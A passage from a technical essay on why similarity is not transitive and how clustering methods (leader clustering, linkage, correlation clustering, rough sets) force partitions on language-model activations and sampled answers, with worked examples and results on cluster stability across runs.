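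Carnap wanted each circle to stand for a property, so that two things share a property exactly when they are similar. He also required that things with the same neighbours have the same properties, and that no property be superfluous. He tested the method on twelve musical sounds, some chords and some single tones, counting two sounds as similar if they had a tone in common. The goal was to recover the tones from the similar pairs alone.

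Carnap's method recovered five of the six tones (c, d, f, g and a) but missed e. Every sound that contained e also contained c, so the chord c–e had the same neighbours as c alone and got the same description. Two other circles matched no tone. One contained the chords d–f–a, f–a, c–e–a and c–f. Any two of these share a tone, but no tone is in all four. Carnap could discard both circles because the other five already covered every similar pair. He acknowledged that in general several sets of circles can meet his requirements, and the list of pairs then doesn't determine which to use.

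Nelson Goodman, a severe critic of Carnap, called a group like the one with four chords an imperfect community. *Similarity Field Theory* (Ng, 2025) describes Goodman's example of three discs, one red and green, one green and blue, and one blue and red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour is on all three. Three discs that all had some red would produce the same list of similar pairs.

Activations may all be close to one another and still have no common property for a label to name. The vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) have cosines of 0.5 with one another, and so do (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). If each coordinate stands for a feature, the four-dimensional vectors all contain the first feature, but no feature is in all three of the three-dimensional vectors. Because the two sets have the same lengths and cosines, a rotation would turn one into the other, and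 a researcher can only tell them apart by knowing which directions are features.

*Structures and Procedures* (W. M. Goodman, 1986) defends Carnap against Nelson Goodman. It distinguishes a logical definition of similarity circles from a step-by-step procedure for building them, and describes a computer program that avoids the counterexample. But a program given only a list of pairs can't distinguish two cases that produce the same list, so the discs remain a problem unless the program has more information.

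Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack", and W. V. Quine found something "logically repugnant" about it. *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* argues that similarity can be analysed exactly even though it isn't transitive. Things form a graph, with a line between each similar pair. A thing's neighbourhood is everything similar to it, and one thing ranks below another if the first's neighbourhood is contained in the second's. This ordering connects similarity to established parts of mathematics such as topology.

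Closeness alone does determine a partition, since "has the same neighbourhood as" is an equivalence relation, but the partition is seldom useful. In the paper's example with seven elements, only two have the same neighbourhood, which leaves six groups. In the whole-number example, every number has a different neighbourhood, so each is in a group of its own. The opposite approach is to group all elements connected by a chain of similar pairs, which would put all the whole numbers together. The reply successfully answers the charge that similarity is too unclear for logic, but it doesn't provide a way to sort activations into concepts.

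### How people judge similarity

People's judgements of similarity do not always obey even the basic rules of distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested them against three such rules: nothing is closer to a thing than the thing itself, the distance between two things is the same in both directions, and the triangle inequality holds. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, which breaks the second rule.

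Tversky explains this by treating each thing as a set of features, A or B, instead of a point. The similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the three terms cover the features that a and b share, those that only a has and those that only b has. The constants θ, α and β weight these terms. Suppose the shared features have a prominence of 4, those unique to North Korea 2 and those unique to China 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, while China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5. No distance can reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a.

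Tversky also gives an example, based on one from William James, in which similarity is not transitive. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Vectors can have the same pattern. If one coordinate stands for being in the Caribbean and another for communism, Jamaica is (1, 0), Cuba is (1, 1) and Russia is (0, 1). The cosine between Cuba and either of the others is 0.71, but the cosine between Jamaica and Russia is 0. Things that combine several features are likely to form such chains, and on the usual account of language models, most activations combine several features.

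It is harder to show that people break the triangle inequality. Tversky was careful not to claim that the example refutes it, because ratings of dissimilarity have no natural zero. For instance, ratings of 1, 1 and 5 break the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which do not. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, looked for a stricter test. They assumed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance, a widely used law in psychology, which turns the triangle inequality into

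Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C) ≤ Sim(A, C)

In one study, 431 people rated pairs from 40 triplets, such as razor, knife and fork, on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings were then rescaled to between 0 and 1. According to the study, people's ratings can violate the inequality.

This result depends on the exponential law and on treating the rating scale as linear. It also doesn't rule out cosine as a model of human similarity, because cosines violate the same inequality. In the earlier example, 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64, but the third cosine was 0.28. Asymmetry is the stronger evidence against geometric models. *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* (Kaushik and Thompson, 2024) still describes such effects as difficult for modern geometric models to capture. A cluster of nearby activations may therefore differ from the group a person would form, even if the distances reflect everything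 the person knows about the items.

### When gaps make closeness transitive

Closeness is transitive in some samples, exactly when the activations fall into groups where every distance within a group is at most the threshold and every distance between groups is above it. Then if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three must be in the same group, so A is close to C. In Kuznetsov's terms, every connected part of the graph is a clique, meaning a line joins every pair of its members.

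The activations 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11 meet this condition for any threshold from 2 up to, but not including, 8. Such a threshold exists only if the groups are narrower than the gaps between them. Suppose instead that one group contains the whole numbers from 0 to 9 and another those from 14 to 23. The gap between them is 5, but each group is 9 wide, so any threshold large enough to make all the members of a group close to one another also makes some members of different groups close.

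High dimensions can make it easier to separate groups by distance. For example, suppose two round clouds in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and centres 60 apart. Two activations from the same cloud are about √(2 × 2,304) ≈ 68 apart, and two from different clouds are about √(4,608 + 3,600) ≈ 91 apart. Both distances vary by only about 1, so a threshold of 79 separates the clouds almost perfectly, even though their centres are closer together than two typical members of the same cloud. The gap is clear because distances bunch together, which also helps produce hubs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their distances are likely to be more spread out and any gaps less clear.

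Evidence suggests that language model activations don't have clean gaps throughout. If they did, the number of regions in Exemplar Partitioning would stay the same as the threshold moved across a gap. Rumbelow's counts at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B kept rising as the threshold became stricter, though a narrow gap could lie between two of the thresholds tested. With clean gaps, the order of the text also wouldn't matter, because the first activation from each group would be close to every other member and to nothing outside, but Rumbelow found that the regions depend heavily on the order.

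The condition may still hold in some places. Rumbelow reports that small, dense regions are stable because whichever member becomes the exemplar is close to all the others. Rumbelow suspects that the instability may be impossible to remove in large or evenly filled parts of the space.

A gap in the distances can also be trivial. Nielsen and colleagues compared Pythia's final activations for fragments from a collection of books, and found no two activations less than 15 apart and only two distances below 20. At a threshold of 15, closeness is transitive only because no activation is close to any other.

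Even a useful gap exists only in the sample. Activation space is continuous, so short steps can connect any two points in it, and new text can produce activations inside the gap. For the sample 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, suitable thresholds lie between 2 and 8, but adding 6 narrows that range to between 2 and 4. If 4 is added as well, closeness is transitive only at thresholds that isolate every activation or put them all in one group.

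## Ways of forcing a partition and what each gives up

Unless the activations have clean gaps between them, any partition will separate some close activations or group some distant ones. Four points on a line are enough to compare the ways of choosing a partition. Suppose A is at 0, B at 0.8, C at 1.6 and D at 2.5, and two points count as close if they are at most 1 apart. The only close pairs are then A and B, B and C, and C and D. Below, a slash separates groups, so AB/CD puts A with B and C with D.

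### Approximations from above and below

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define sameness, for example by saying that two patches have the same perceived colour if nobody can tell them apart. In work from 1986 and 1990, Timothy Williamson considered two ways to replace a non-transitive relation with an equivalence relation.

One replacement is the smallest equivalence relation that contains the original. It adds only the pairs needed to make the relation transitive. Because A is close to B and B to C, it must add the pair AC. It must also add BD, and then AD, which puts all four points in one group. This replacement is always unique, because the intersection of all equivalence relations that contain the original is also an equivalence relation.

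The other replacement is a largest equivalence relation inside the original, which removes pairs instead of adding them. The partition AB/CD removes only the pair BC, while A/BC/D removes AB and CD. Both count as largest because merging any two groups in either partition would put together points that aren't close. Williamson suggested that one might prefer the partition with the fewest groups, here AB/CD, but did not recommend this as a general rule.

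Standard clustering methods produce both replacements. Single linkage, stopped at a distance of 1, joins every close pair and so puts all four points together. This effect, called chaining, can extend a cluster to any length. A row of 100 points spaced 0.9 apart forms a single cluster, although its ends are 89.1 apart. De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, object that the same approach would make orange and yellow the same colour, and would leave only one colour overall.

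Complete linkage, stopped at the same distance, never groups two points that aren't close. Its result depends on whether it merges AB or BC first, and both pairs are 0.8 apart. With B at 0.79, AB merges first and the groups are AB/CD, but moving B to 0.81 makes BC merge first and changes every group, giving A/BC/D.

Single linkage is still useful for finding the widest gap. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to find neurons that respond to particular languages. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups, choosing the split that minimizes the activation overlap between the most similar pair of languages in different groups. The smaller group becomes the neuron's candidate set of languages. On the four points, the same rule gives ABC/D, because the gap between C and D is the widest. The rule always returns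 two groups, even if the languages form a continuum, so the split alone is not evidence that the neuron responds selectively to any language.

### Making the fewest mistakes

De Clercq and Horsten argue that a replacement can both add pairs to the original relation and remove pairs from it, and that the best replacement makes the fewest changes. Computer scientists call the search for this replacement correlation clustering.

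| Partition | Distant pairs joined | Close pairs split | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | AC, BD, AD | none | 3 |
| AB/CD | none | BC | 1 |
| A/BC/D | none | AB, CD | 2 |
| ABC/D | AC | CD | 2 |
| A/BCD | BD | AB | 2 |
| A/B/C/D | none | AB, BC, CD | 3 |

AB/CD is the best partition, and it happens to group only objects that are close to each other. De Clercq and Horsten give an example with five objects, a to e, in which the best partition both adds and removes pairs. The related pairs are ac, ad, bc, bd, cd and de. Putting all five objects in one group adds four pairs, and the best partition that only removes pairs removes three. Grouping a, b, c and d and leaving e alone adds ab and removes de, for a total of two changes.

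The advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 100 objects are all related to one another, a is related to all but one of them, and e is related to only one. Joining everything then makes 101 mistakes and only removing pairs makes at least 99, but putting a with the hundred and leaving e out still makes two. A single missing link can therefore cause many mistakes for a method that never joins distant points, as can a single extra link for one that never splits close ones.

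Several partitions can tie for the fewest mistakes. Without D, for example, ABC, AB/C and A/BC each make one. De Clercq and Horsten suggest giving each pair a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If the confidence that two things belong together is 0.64, joining them counts as 0.36 of a mistake and splitting them counts as 0.64. They expect exact ties to be very rare with this method. But near-ties would remain, and a slight change in the confidences could then switch the result to a different partition.

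Another response to ties, which Williamson also discussed, is to accept only what all the best partitions agree on. This helps little if the candidates are the two largest relations inside closeness, AB/CD and A/BC/D. Both separate AC, BD and AD, but they disagree about AB, BC and CD, the three close pairs.

New data can also overturn the best partition. Suppose a fifth point, E, arrives at 1.2, close to B and C but not to A or D. The best partition is now A/BEC/D, with two mistakes. It separates A from B and C from D, although none of the original distances has changed. De Clercq and Horsten point out that people who classify things, such as biologists, often want to avoid this, because a category should keep its meaning as new specimens arrive. They find that the safest way to protect existing groups is to allow only removals and not to count mistakes. In the example, this permits AB/E/CD,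 which keeps the old groups intact but makes three mistakes.

Finding the partition with the fewest mistakes is also NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though De Clercq and Horsten add that fairly simple methods find it in most cases. A largest relation inside closeness is easy to find, but finding one with the fewest possible groups is NP-complete.

Whether a partition should minimize mistakes depends on why transitivity fails. If true groups exist and the measurements of closeness are noisy, most mistakes are errors in the data, and the partition that overrides the fewest measurements is a sensible estimate of the true groups. But A and C are 1.6 apart because of their positions, not noise. When activations are spread evenly along a path, there may be no true groups to recover.

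### Representatives and the order of arrival

Prototype methods group points by whether they have the same nearest prototype, rather than by whether they are close to each other. Having the same nearest prototype is a transitive relation because each point has only one, given a rule for breaking ties. The difficulty is then choosing the prototypes.

Leader clustering, which Rumbelow uses for Exemplar Partitioning, takes its prototypes (exemplars) from the points as they arrive, so the partition can depend on their order. If the points arrive in the order A, B, C, D, then A becomes an exemplar and B joins it. C is 1.6 from A, which is too far to join it, so C becomes a new exemplar and D joins C, giving AB/CD. If B arrives first, A and C are both close enough to join it but D isn't, so the result is ABC/D.

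The four points can arrive in 24 orders. If a point exactly halfway between two exemplars joins the older one, ten orders give AB/CD, eight give ABC/D and six give A/BCD. AB/CD splits B from C, which are exactly as close as A and B. The other two results each split a close pair and also join a pair that isn't close. For example, ABC/D splits C from D and joins A and C. Leader clustering therefore doesn't guarantee that close points share a cluster or that points sharing a cluster are close, and it doesn't try to minimise the mistakes either.

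K-means doesn't depend on the order, but its partition can depend on where the centroids start. It produces AB/CD if they start at A and D, and ABC/D if they start at C and D.

Rumbelow writes that the dependence on order can't be removed from leader clustering. Sorting the activations in some fixed way first would make the result repeatable, but the choice of sorting rule would be just as arbitrary. The reason doesn't depend on the algorithm. Without D, the three remaining points are symmetrical, since A and C are both 0.8 from B. A rule that uses only distances can't distinguish A from C, so it can't put B with one and not the other. It has to group all three, separate all three, or group A with C and leave B out. To produce AB/C, it needs something else, such as the order of arrival or a random start. Williamson made the related point that the trouble comes from a symmetrical situation,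 in which two things are related to a third but not to each other, and so doubted that finer criteria would help much.

Leader clustering guarantees that every member of a cluster lies within the threshold of the exemplar, so by the triangle inequality any two members lie within twice the threshold of each other. Complete linkage keeps all members within the threshold itself, while single linkage sets no limit. With 1 minus cosine, the distance Rumbelow uses, the limit for leader clustering is nearly four times the threshold.

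The guarantee covers only the activations used to build the dictionary, because later activations are assigned to the nearest exemplar, however far away it is. Leaving distant activations unassigned would preserve the guarantee, but the regions would then no longer cover the whole space.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers who study text from language models face the same choice, and it can affect their results. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how unsure a model is about a question by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and calculating the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. Suppose the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Treating them as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two that mean Paris lowers it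 to 0.33.

Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, given the question. A smaller language model tests for this, and its results matched hand labels about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 95% on another. The procedure is leader clustering with entailment in place of distance, so each new answer is compared only with the first member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues justify this shortcut by noting that sameness of meaning is transitive.

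Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their test isn't strictly transitive. The judging model makes errors and sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent, so the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They report no noticeable problem, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut. This is plausible for short factual answers. But when they made the sampling much more random, many answers were nonsensical and the judging model's accuracy dropped to 61%, so the grouping is least reliable where the answers vary most.

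With the same answers and the same judgements, the choice of partition can change the entropy enough to make the model look completely certain or quite unsure. If A, B, C and D were equally likely answers and only neighbouring pairs passed the test, the entropy would be 0 for ABCD, 0.56 for ABC/D, 0.69 for AB/CD and 1.04 for A/BC/D.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, use entailment groups to find topics on which a model gives unusually uniform answers that other models don't share. Their method starts a group with the first ungrouped answer, adds every later ungrouped answer that matches it, then repeats this with the next ungrouped answer, never revising an assignment. They argue that this is safe because equivalence is transitive, which is true of meaning but not necessarily of the judge's decisions.

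Their written description and pseudocode also differ. The description keeps each grouped answer in its group, but the pseudocode doesn't check whether an answer is already grouped, so a later group can take an answer from an earlier one. With the points in the order A, C, B, D, the description gives AB/CD and the pseudocode gives A/BCD. Both would always give the same groups if the judge's decisions were transitive.

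The order can also change which topics the method reports. Min and colleagues sample six answers per prompt and normally require an entropy of at most 0.3. Even a five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.45, so a prompt qualifies only if all six answers form one group, which requires the first answer to match the other five. Suppose one answer matches all the others, but two of the others don't match each other. The prompt qualifies if the answer that matches all the others comes first, and fails if either of the mismatched two does.

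*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) adapts the approach to models that describe images and uses a different rule. It tests every pair of answers, links those that entail each other and treats each connected set as a group. The order of the answers no longer affects the groups, but chaining can now occur. *VISTA* pools ten answers from each of six models, or 60 per question. If these truly formed two groups of 30, there would be 900 pairs across the groups, and a single wrong link would merge them. If each of those pairs independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly linked, the chance of a merger would be 59%. *VISTA* also instructs the judge to ignore differences in detail, which makes links between slightly different answers more likely.

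Liao and colleagues flag a model only if its answers are both uniform and different from those of other models. A wrong link within one model's answers can make them look more uniform than they are, and a wrong link to another model's answers can hide a real difference. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of the 142 flagged cases, so false alarms seem rare. The reviewers didn't look for cases the method had missed, and Liao and colleagues say the number of missed cases is unknown. Chaining could therefore have hidden cases without affecting the number the reviewers confirmed.

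*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groupings of answers with a person's. The researchers used GPT-4-turbo to generate questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming a continent. A person removed duplicates and unsuitable questions, leaving 131, and GPT-4o-mini answered each one 100 times. One annotator then grouped the answers by meaning. The automatic methods were greedy entailment clustering, with either a language model or a smaller classifier judging entailment, and density clustering of the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning).

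The table gives averages for questions where the annotator found more than one group. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the method and the annotator both put together or both kept apart, so it penalises the same two kinds of mistake as correlation clustering. Normalised mutual information also measures agreement, and is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalised mutual information |
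|---|---|---|
| Entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, smaller classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Agreement falls as DBSCAN's radius grows. Chaining would have this effect, since DBSCAN links neighbouring core points into one cluster, but even without chaining, a larger radius makes more pairs of different answers count as close. At the smallest radius, DBSCAN does nearly as well as entailment, so the choice of threshold matters at least as much here as the method.

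The results don't show whether greedy grouping is better than connected sets, because McCabe and colleagues didn't apply both rules to the same entailment judgements. Doing so would take little compute. Shuffling the answers before each greedy run would also show how often their order changes a group.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

The mistakes so far concern a single set of points. In 2002, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg asked how a clustering method should behave when the distances change. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) restates his three conditions:

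- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the method produce it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the clusters unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no method that turns distances into a partition can meet all three conditions, although any two are compatible. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) states a closely related result for points in ordinary space. A scale-invariant, consistent method can't put all the points in one cluster for some distances and partition them differently for others.

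Scale invariance, consistency and richness contradict one another. Richness requires that a method put four points in one cluster for some set of distances, d₁, and give AB/CD for another, d₂. Multiplying d₂ by a small enough number makes every distance smaller than the corresponding one in d₁. By scale invariance, the method must still give AB/CD. But the new distances are also a shrunken version of d₁, under which all the points were in one cluster, so by consistency the method must keep them in one cluster.

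Single linkage shows what a researcher gives up by dropping each condition. If the threshold stays at 1, the method isn't scale-invariant, because doubling all the distances puts each of the four points in its own cluster. If the number of clusters stays at two, the method isn't rich, because it can never produce three. A threshold that depends on the data, such as 40% of the largest distance, avoids both problems but isn't consistent. For points at 0, 2 and 4.5, this threshold is 1.8, and all three points are separate. Moving the last point to 10 only stretches distances between clusters, but it raises the threshold to 4, which merges the other two points.

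Rumbelow's threshold also depends on the data, because it is a percentile of the distances. Adding unusual text to the sample could change whether two ordinary activations count as close, even though the distance between them is the same. K-means with a fixed k gives up richness, because it can't produce any other number of clusters.

Several replies to the theorem reject one of the conditions. Consistency is the most doubtful. Suppose a cluster contains ten activations, and the distances within each half shrink a hundredfold while the distances between the halves stay the same. The activations now look like two tight clusters, but consistency requires the method to keep reporting one. A weaker condition, refinement-consistency, allows the cluster to split, but replacing consistency with it doesn't resolve the conflict by itself. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* notes that methods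 can satisfy refinement-consistency and scale invariance if they also never have to put every point in its own cluster. The paper also argues that richness is a poor requirement, because it makes learning clusters from a sample impossible in general.

*Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) considers points joined in a network, where each cluster may be required to be connected. The contradiction remains for any connected network of three or more points even if richness is limited to connected partitions, so the paper proposes a new version of consistency.

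*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) shows that a method that returns a whole tree of clusters can meet the corresponding versions of all three conditions. For example, single linkage on the four points produces a tree in which A, B and C join at a distance of 0.8 and D joins at 0.9, without choosing a single partition. But someone who wants one label per activation still has to cut the tree, and the original theorem applies to any fixed rule for cutting it.

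The theorem is less damaging for activations than it sounds. Scale invariance matters little once researchers rescale every activation to length one, because cosine distances always lie between 0 and 2. Few researchers need a method that could produce every possible partition. The theorem mainly explains why every choice of k or threshold has side effects, and it doesn't imply that a particular clustering is wrong.

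### Overlapping groups and rough sets

An alternative to forcing a partition is to use a cover, a collection of groups that together contain everything but may overlap. *Defining Rough Sets Using Tolerances Compatible with an Equivalence* (Järvinen, Kovács and Radeleczki, 2018) describes the most natural cover for a tolerance relation. It consists of blocks, which are the same as Carnap's similarity circles. The things in a block are all related to each other, and nothing outside it is related to all of them.

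The four points have the blocks AB, BC and CD. Two points are close exactly when some block contains both, and this holds for every tolerance relation. But B and C each belong to two blocks, so neither has a single label.

The number of blocks can also become unmanageable. Suppose 30 activations in 20 dimensions form ten equilateral triangles, all centred on the origin, each in a plane at right angles to the others. If every corner is 1 from the origin, two corners of the same triangle are 1.73 apart and two corners of different triangles are 1.41 apart. With a threshold of 1.5, activations are close exactly when they come from different triangles. Choosing one corner from each triangle gives a block, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, blocks. Real activations are unlikely to be arranged this neatly, but the example shows that the blocks needed to record closeness exactly can far outnumber the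 activations.

Rough sets, which Zdzisław Pawlak introduced, keep a single category but give it an uncertain edge. Let T(x) be the set of everything related to x, including x itself. A category X then has a lower and an upper approximation:

lower(X) = all x for which T(x) lies entirely inside X

upper(X) = all x for which T(x) contains at least one member of X

Suppose a researcher has labelled A and B as members of a category, and C and D as outside it. Everything close to A is in the category, so A belongs to the lower approximation and is a certain member. B and C are close to each other but have different labels, so both are borderline. D is close only to C, so it is certainly not a member. The method therefore treats items on both sides of the category's edge as doubtful, although the researcher's labels put B in and C out.

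Järvinen and colleagues combine a strict similarity relation with a loose one. In their medical example, two patients are strictly alike if they have the same results on every relevant test, and loosely alike if they share at least one result. A patient certainly has an illness if everyone strictly alike to them has it, and possibly has it if anyone loosely alike to them does. Patients who are strictly alike must be loosely alike to exactly the same people.

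A researcher could apply this to activations by treating two as strictly alike if they have the same nearest exemplar, and as loosely alike if their exemplars lie within a chosen distance of each other. For a set of activations from text about chemistry, the certain members would be those in regions that contain only chemistry. The possible members would be everything in any region that contains some chemistry, or whose exemplar is within the chosen distance of the exemplar of such a region. Rumbelow already uses this kind of lower approximation, though not under that name, by calling a region harmful only if all its members come from harmful prompts.

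Rough sets need a category to start from, so they can't discover concepts that nobody has labeled. They can show how well a known category fits a set of regions, and which activations those regions can't place definitely inside or outside the category.

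## Whether an activation gets the same cluster twice

Any method that forces a partition on evenly spread activations has to make some arbitrary choices, and it may choose differently next time. Assignment consistency is the extent to which the same activations stay grouped the same way when something changes. Researchers have tested four kinds of change:

- the random start or the order of the data, with the same model and text
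- a small alteration to the input that shouldn't matter, such as noise added to a photograph
- the layer that the activations come from
- the model

Inconsistency between random starts is more worrying than inconsistency between layers. If the clusters change with the random start, they partly reflect the clustering procedure. Clusters may differ between layers only because the network has transformed the activations in between.

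### Measuring agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 7 in one run may be cluster 52 in the next. Pairwise agreement, also called the Rand index, avoids this problem by measuring how often two runs agree on whether a pair of activations belongs together. McCabe and colleagues used it for grouped answers. It overstates the similarity of partitions with many small clusters, because both partitions separate nearly every pair. Two procedures that each assign activations at random to 100 equal clusters agree on about 98% of pairs.

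The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this. Suppose one partition puts P pairs together, the other puts Q together, and T of these pairs are the same. If there are N pairs in all, chance alone would give an expected overlap of E = PQ/N, and

ARI = (T − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones with the same cluster sizes. For the four points on a line, AB/CD puts two of the six pairs together and ABC/D puts three together, so by chance they would share one pair on average (E = 1). They do share one pair, AB (T = 1), so the ARI is 0, even though both partitions treat three of the six pairs the same way, either together or apart. ABC/D and A/BCD have an ARI of −1/3, which is worse than chance. Leader clustering can produce all three partitions, depending on the order of the points. Two random orders give the same partition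 35% of the time, and the average ARI is 0.29.

Another approach matches the clusters themselves. It computes the cosine between every prototype in one run and every prototype in the other, then pairs them one-to-one to maximize the total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. A simpler measure pairs each prototype with its nearest counterpart, even if several share the same one. Suppose one run has prototypes at angles of 0, 10 and 90 degrees and the other has them at 5, 90 and 100 degrees. The average cosine between the first three and their nearest counterparts is 0.997. One-to-one matching gives only 0.72, because only one of the prototypes at 0 and 10 degrees can be paired with the one at 5.

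*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the nearest-counterpart average and a stricter count based on one-to-one matching. The choice of matching method rarely matters in large dictionaries, because one-to-one matching still pairs most prototypes with their nearest counterpart. A chance level for comparison matters more. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, gets one by matching two dictionaries of random vectors.

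Activations can change cluster between runs even when the prototypes match closely. Suppose activations lie evenly along an arc from 0 to 80 degrees. One run puts prototypes at 0 and 60 degrees, and another puts them at 20 and 80. Both matched pairs have a cosine of 0.94, but the boundary between the clusters moves from 30 to 50 degrees, so a quarter of the activations change cluster. Most published figures are cosines between matched prototypes, which are a slightly easier test than whether an activation gets the same cluster twice.

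Round-trip matching uses shared prompts to compare regions between models. Neither cosine measure works for this, because the models' activation spaces can differ in dimension and have unrelated coordinates. The researcher takes a region in model A, runs its exemplar's prompt through model B, and finds the region that contains the resulting activation. The researcher then runs that region's exemplar prompt through A. If the resulting activation falls in the original region, the two regions match.

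Suppose A groups five prompts as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, with exemplars 1 and 4, and B groups them as {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, with exemplars 2 and 3. A's first region returns to itself, because its exemplar, 1, is in B's first region, whose exemplar, 2, is in A's first region. A's second region doesn't, because its exemplar, 4, is in B's second region, whose exemplar, 3, is in A's first region. The rate is therefore 50%. If B's second exemplar were 5, the rate would be 100% with the same groups.

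### Shuffling the text

Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning by building dictionaries from the Pile with the text in five different orders, at each of three thresholds. All the dictionaries used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the same centre. Rumbelow matched the regions of each pair of dictionaries one-to-one, using the averages of their members because these depend less on text order than the exemplars do. A region's stability is its average cosine similarity to its matches in the other four dictionaries.

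Across all regions, stability averaged 0.70 to 0.73, which is an angle of roughly 45 degrees. By comparison, the nearest of 5,000 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine below 0.1.

Random directions are too easy a comparison, however. In a finished dictionary, nearly every activation from similar text lies within the threshold of some exemplar. An exemplar from one dictionary will therefore usually have a fairly close counterpart in another, even if the activations form no groups. Matching averages one-to-one makes a close counterpart less certain, but a fair baseline would still be well above zero. The same effect could explain why the finest dictionaries had the highest average stability, since a stricter threshold puts the nearest exemplar closer.

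Rumbelow also looked for a way to predict which regions are stable from a single dictionary. The proposed statistic is

D = log₁₀(n c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the region's coherence, the length of the average of its members after each has been rescaled to length one. Averaging more members reduces the noise in a region's average, and members that point in different directions increase it. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has D = 2.4, while one with five members and a coherence of 0.9 has D = 0.6.

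The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds, where 1 would mean that the regions had the same order by D as by stability. The table divides the regions into fifths by D and gives the average stability of each fifth.

| Regions by D | About 300 regions | About 1,240 regions | About 4,930 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Second fifth | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
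| Middle fifth | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Highest fifth | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Most of the predictive power comes from the member count, which on its own has a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with stability, compared with 0.30 to 0.43 for coherence. The cosine between an exemplar and its region's average, which measures how well the exemplar represents the region, correlates slightly negatively with stability. Rumbelow's explanation is that in an evenly filled part of the space, any exemplar is representative but the boundaries around it are arbitrary.

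D is useful for deciding which regions to set aside before interpreting the rest. The remaining regions aren't necessarily stable, because even the best fifth move by about 35 degrees on average. Rumbelow attributes part of this movement to boundaries that shift whenever an exemplar changes, which lowers every matched cosine by a similar amount.

The results also don't show how many activations change region. Regions with many members are more stable, so the typical activation may belong to a more stable region than the typical region in the table. But a region's boundary can shift even when its average is stable, and activations near the boundary could then change region. Assigning the same new text with two of the dictionaries and computing the ARI would settle the question with little effort.

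### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

SAEs start from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

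Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew and as more features were allowed to be active at once, but it rose with longer training. Some of the unshared features still had labels that predicted their activity well, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

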